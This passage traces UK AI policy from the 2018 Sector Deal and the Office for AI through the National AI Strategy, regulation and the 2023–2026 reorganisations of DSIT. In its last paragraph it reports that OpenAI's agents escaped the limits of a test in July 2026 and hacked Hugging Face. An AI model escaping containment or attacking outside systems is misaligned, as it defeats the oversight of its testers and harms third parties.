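The main problem was delay. The centres had to agree contracts with large NHS trusts and then install data systems before any project could start, and pathology departments were still moving from glass slides to digital images. SQW recommended allowing five years or more for investments of this kind. The government's AI mission had a deadline of 2030, so the delays used up much of the time available.

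### Computing and trustworthy machines

Some spending on AI from the same period was largely unrelated to the deal's original list. The government put £172 million over five years into the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation in north-west England, which helps businesses use AI and quantum computing, and IBM put in £38 million. UKRI's £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme paid for university research on when people can rely on machines that act without direct human control.

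The deal did little to give researchers computing power. In 2022 ministers commissioned a review of the subject, led by the Cambridge machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani. In March 2023, after BEIS had been abolished, his panel recommended a national AI research facility with about 3,000 advanced processors.

### How the deal ended

The government followed its May 2019 review of the deal with a second progress report in May 2021. Both mainly list what ministers had announced, launched or funded. The 2021 report names 18 companies sponsoring master's degrees but does not give the number of students, and the programme was then well short of its target. It lists the doctoral centres as 1,000 new PhDs, although most of those students had yet to start.

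Both lists include work from outside the deal. Both count the five medical imaging centres, which were funded by a programme that grew out of the separate Sector Deal for life sciences. The 2021 list also includes the Hartree centre, whose £210 million is more than a fifth of the AI deal's headline figure, and Britain's membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that did not exist in 2018.

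The UK government was more candid about data trusts in the 2019 report, explaining that its three pilots had covered only "scoping and co-design", the first stages of setting up a trust.

Neither report compares spending with the £945 million or estimates what would have happened without the deal. Adding up the programme evaluations would not fill that gap, because they use different methods and leave out most of EPSRC's research grants. Most of the evaluations appeared after the Industrial Strategy and the council that assessed it had ended. Officials later withdrew the 2019 progress report, with a notice directing readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy that a Labour government published in June 2025.

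## What did the Office for AI do, and where did its work go?

BEIS and DCMS began hiring for the Office for AI in early 2018, before they published the Sector Deal. They advertised for a head at deputy director level, the lowest grade of the senior civil service, on a salary of £65,000 to £80,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel*. Research Professional News reported that they appointed Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, in May. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, became an adviser to the Office.

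The Office reported to directors in both departments and was accountable to both secretaries of state, the BEIS minister George Freeman said in a January 2022 written answer on Parallel Parliament. An MP had asked him what the Office's budget would be for the financial year starting that April and where the money would come from. Freeman gave no figure, saying the departments were still planning.

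The lead seems to have moved towards DCMS. The business secretary presented the government's main reply to Parliament on AI in June 2018. A DCMS minister presented the next one in February 2021, and the DCMS secretary presented the National AI Strategy that September. By October 2020 the Office also had a co-head, Lorna Gratton, DCMS's director of digital and technology policy. She had taken over that May, when her predecessor left to work on Covid testing.

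### The AI Council

The AI Council, the committee of outside experts meant to oversee the deal, started late. It should have been at work in June 2018, but ministers were still considering its terms and members, and in May 2019 it had not yet met. Once it started, it met quarterly. Its members came from companies, universities and the public sector, and included Wendy Hall.

The Council was in a weak position to oversee anything because the Office for AI was also its secretariat. The Council mostly gave advice. One working group dealt with public understanding of AI, and another worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on legal arrangements for sharing data. By then, the government was largely no longer responsible for data trusts. Companies were wary of sharing data with competitors, and the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, had taken over the work from the government's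 pilots.

In January 2021 the Council published its *AI Roadmap*, with 16 recommendations. The main one was for the government to write a national AI strategy. The Council also wanted ministers to state which public data they would release, on what terms and by when. The government adopted the main recommendation within eight months, which makes the *Roadmap* the clearest case of the Council changing policy. However, a House of Lords committee had also asked for a strategy a month before the *Roadmap* was published.

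### Guidance for the public sector

At first the Office mainly supported industry. It helped run the skills programmes and commissioned labour market research, in which half of the firms surveyed said a lack of suitable candidates had affected their business plans. From 2019 it also advised other parts of government on how to use AI. It published a guide for the public sector with the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office team for online public services, and worked with GDS and the Alan Turing Institute on advice about ethics and safety.

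Ministers gave one detailed example of the AI use they had in mind. The agency that regulates vehicle testing wanted to find garages that issued fraudulent MOT certificates, which show that a car is roadworthy. It ran a clustering model, which groups similar cases, on three months of test data. It combined the results with each garage's disciplinary record to produce a risk score, and ranked garages and testers by score.

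The Office also wrote guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, used them to design a marketplace in which suppliers had to commit to bidding only for contracts whose ethical and technical requirements they could meet. When peers asked Gratton in October 2020 whether the government needed better ways to make departments comply, she said it "remains to be seen". She also conceded that the guidelines might not have reached local councils.

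Later evidence suggests that the guidance had limited reach. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports a survey of 87 public bodies from autumn 2023, in which 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. By then several teams besides the Office had written some of the guidance, and some bodies told the auditors that they found it hard to navigate and did not know where to get a definitive answer.

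The Office represented Britain in the Global Partnership on AI, which Britain had joined as a founding member. In September 2020 Britain and the United States signed a declaration on cooperation in AI research. In 2021 ministers promised to pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on international technical standards.

### The National AI Strategy

The Office published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) six months after Kwasi Kwarteng scrapped the Industrial Strategy. Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, the new DCMS secretary, signed the foreword. The strategy was a ten-year plan to invest in what AI developers need, spread AI to every industry and region, and govern it well. Hall and Pesenti had covered most of the first two aims in 2017, but the third was largely new.

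So was the attention to long-term risk. Ministers wrote that the government took seriously the risk from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities or better whose goals conflict with people's interests. They added that their first concern was the effect of existing systems, and that AI could disrupt society long before anyone built a general one. The strategy gave the government three tasks on long-term risk:

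- The Office for AI was to coordinate how departments assessed long-term safety, including whether the government had enough technical expertise.
- Within six months, the government was to set up "horizon scanning", a regular search for early signs of new risks.
- Over a year or more, officials were to work with the security services, the military and researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.

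This was unusually direct language for a government in 2021. The tasks were limited to assessing and coordinating, and gave nobody the power to inspect or test an AI system. When ministers wanted to test advanced models two years later, they set up a separate body, the AI Safety Institute.

The strategy's weak point was its delivery. Ministers promised a detailed plan and published indicators. They made the Office responsible for both delivering the strategy and monitoring progress, the same two roles it had under the Sector Deal. The Office set up a group of officials from across government to oversee the work, but the group disbanded in March 2022, six months after the strategy appeared. DSIT created a new board in October 2023. The National Audit Office found that an action plan published in July 2022 summarised activity but had no outcome measures for the strategy's aim that the public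 sector should set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. The auditors looked only at the public sector, so their criticism does not cover the strategy's work on research, business or regulation.

### Regulation without a new law

In 2018 the government and the Lords agreed that a general AI law would be a mistake and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. The financial regulator would deal with AI in banking, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. By early 2021 the Office sat on a working group where 32 regulators and other organisations discussed how to do this.

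Ministers gave several reasons for the approach in the 2021 strategy. They said that many harms involving AI, such as discrimination, are older problems in a new form. They also argued that uses of AI differ so much that somebody would have to settle the details case by case even under a general law, and that regulators who already know an industry can act sooner than Parliament can agree on rules for every industry.

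They also listed its problems. Regulators might contradict each other, so that a company selling the same software to banks and hospitals would face two sets of demands. Their responsibilities could overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The debate could also narrow to data protection, where the law was most developed, although many AI systems use no personal data. The strategy set out three main options:

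1. Remove existing rules that held back innovation unnecessarily.
2. Keep the existing approach and give regulators the freedom to apply it.
3. Add principles or rules for AI that apply across all industries.

The Office was to choose between them in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022. In July 2022 the government instead published a preliminary paper that combined the second and third options. Existing regulators would apply a shared set of principles, and there would be no new AI law. The White Paper followed in March 2023, about a year late and from a different department. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, summarised it to Parliament as five principles for existing regulators and a central team to look for gaps and overlaps.

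The central team addressed some of the problems listed in 2021 but left open what would happen if a regulator ignored the principles or lacked the staff to apply them. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked them to publish their plans by April. Donelan accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action", though she thought it was too early to legislate, and set out initial ideas for binding rules on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems.

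### Who was in charge?

The Lords Select Committee on AI raised this question before the Office had a head. In its report of 16 April 2018, the committee recommended that the Office write a national policy framework for AI and coordinate the new bodies, which would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. It also wanted annual reports to Parliament, and it wanted the government to make clear who "around the Cabinet table" was responsible.

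UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that the reply came in June with a covering letter from ministers Sam Gyimah and Margot James. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) answered this group of recommendations with three paragraphs about the Alan Turing Institute. It did not name a responsible Cabinet minister, and on annual reports it referred to the existing arrangements for the Industrial Strategy.

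Peers put the question again in October 2020 to Amanda Solloway, the science minister at BEIS, and Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister at DCMS (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Solloway said she had asked for a grid of responsibilities because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". The grid showed the Office for AI as the centre of policy expertise, while GDS and the Cabinet Office handled the use of AI and data inside government.

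Dinenage admitted that the grid looked complicated but thought the arrangement was a strength. If one minister were responsible for AI, she argued, other departments might lose interest. She had seen the danger as a health minister, when officials drafted a strategy for carers that left out children at school and people on benefits. The strategy improved once seven departments worked on it. Lord Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument he had heard against a single AI minister.

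Dinenage was right that health or education ministers have to take an interest in AI themselves. But her example, the carers strategy, shows the limits of her argument, because it had a lead department that brought the others in. The Lords wanted a similar lead for AI, and the Office could hardly provide it, since a deputy director cannot settle a dispute between Cabinet ministers.

The Liaison Committee was not persuaded either. It published its report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December 2020. The first conclusion in UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) is that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better. The committee recommended a Cabinet committee on AI, whose first task would be to commission a five-year strategy.

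In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers said that DCMS and BEIS shared AI policy, GDS handled uptake across government, and this arrangement helped spread the benefits. They deferred the question of a Cabinet committee to the strategy they were considering. That strategy came seven months later and covered ten years instead of the five the Lords had wanted, but AI policy stayed divided between the two departments. The House of Lords did not debate its report until 25 May 2022, 17 months after publication (Hansard, 2022).

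### Into one department and out again

Rishi Sunak ended the joint arrangement on 7 February 2023, when he broke up BEIS. Sunak (2023) told Parliament that he wanted one department focused on turning scientific and technical innovations into practical solutions. The new department, DSIT, combined BEIS's science work with the digital side of DCMS. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) lists AI regulation among the department's priorities. Michelle Donelan became DSIT's first secretary of state, and the Office for AI now answered to her alone.

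DSIT also took over UKRI, the Intellectual Property Office and the National Physical Laboratory, three of the bodies outside the Office through which BEIS had influenced AI. The Competition and Markets Authority went to the new Department for Business and Trade, and the security screening of takeovers went to the Cabinet Office.

A year later, on 6 February 2024, Donelan announced that AI had become central to the work of DSIT and the wider government, so a separate "Office for AI" brand was no longer needed. The Office's work continued in an AI Policy Directorate, which together with the AI Safety Institute had roughly 200 officials, ten of them working on a central register of AI risks, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. On the same day, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had set up to consider ethics separately from growth, became the Responsible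 Technology Adoption Unit. The new name referred to getting organisations to use AI.

Responsibility for AI was still divided between DSIT and the Cabinet Office, and in March 2024 the National Audit Office warned that neither had overall responsibility for its use in public services. The Labour government elected that July moved GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI (a team that builds AI tools for the civil service) into DSIT (Trendall, 2024, *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff*). For the next two years, one department was responsible for AI policy, public sector AI, digital government and research funding.

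Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister. The table shows where its main responsibilities went and where they had been before.

| Work | Before February 2023 | February 2023 to July 2024 | July 2024 to July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | BEIS and DCMS | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI in public services | mainly Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office and DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with GDS in DCMS |
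| Testing of advanced AI | none | DSIT, from late 2023 | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and research funding | BEIS | DSIT | DSIT | Business department (BIST) |
| Telecoms and online safety | DCMS | DSIT | DSIT | DCMS |
| Security screening of takeovers | BEIS | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Business department (BIST) |

The business department is now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). DCMS regained the "Digital" in its name, which it had lost in 2023. AI strategy and the testing body, by then called the AI Security Institute, moved to the centre of government.

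In the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers argued that technology and innovation are the basis of all industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors. They therefore wanted science grouped with business, and telecoms and online safety grouped with the media. Their argument is close to the 2017 description of AI as a general purpose technology, though Sunak had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar belief in technology's importance. The reason for the changes to AI policy was urgency, and a new AI Taskforce, modelled on the one that obtained Covid vaccines, would direct strategy and lead on the use of AI across the public sector.

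Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Officials presented this arrangement as the first time AI had been at the very centre of government. That description is fair for AI strategy, but the Incubator for AI had begun in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street.

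The Institute for Government objected. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the change a mistake and pointed out that most of it restored the arrangements from before DSIT. She acknowledged that DSIT had at first lacked influence over other departments. But it had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost work. She argued that if Burnham doubted DSIT was effective, he should have given it more support. She also doubted that a central position would help, because GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

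Dunlop's description fits science and digital policy better than AI. Before 2023 no minister for AI attended Cabinet and no AI unit answered to the prime minister, so Burnham went some way towards what the Lords had asked for in 2018. Dunlop's point about divided responsibility is stronger. Narayan has posts in two departments, and neither contains GDS, which now includes the Incubator. The people in charge of spreading AI through the public sector are therefore again in different departments from many of the people who build the tools.

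Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September and addressed him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contains eight questions. Four are about AI safety, prompted by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other four are about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder whose chair had taken a job with the AI company Anthropic. DSIT had been responsible for both subjects until July.
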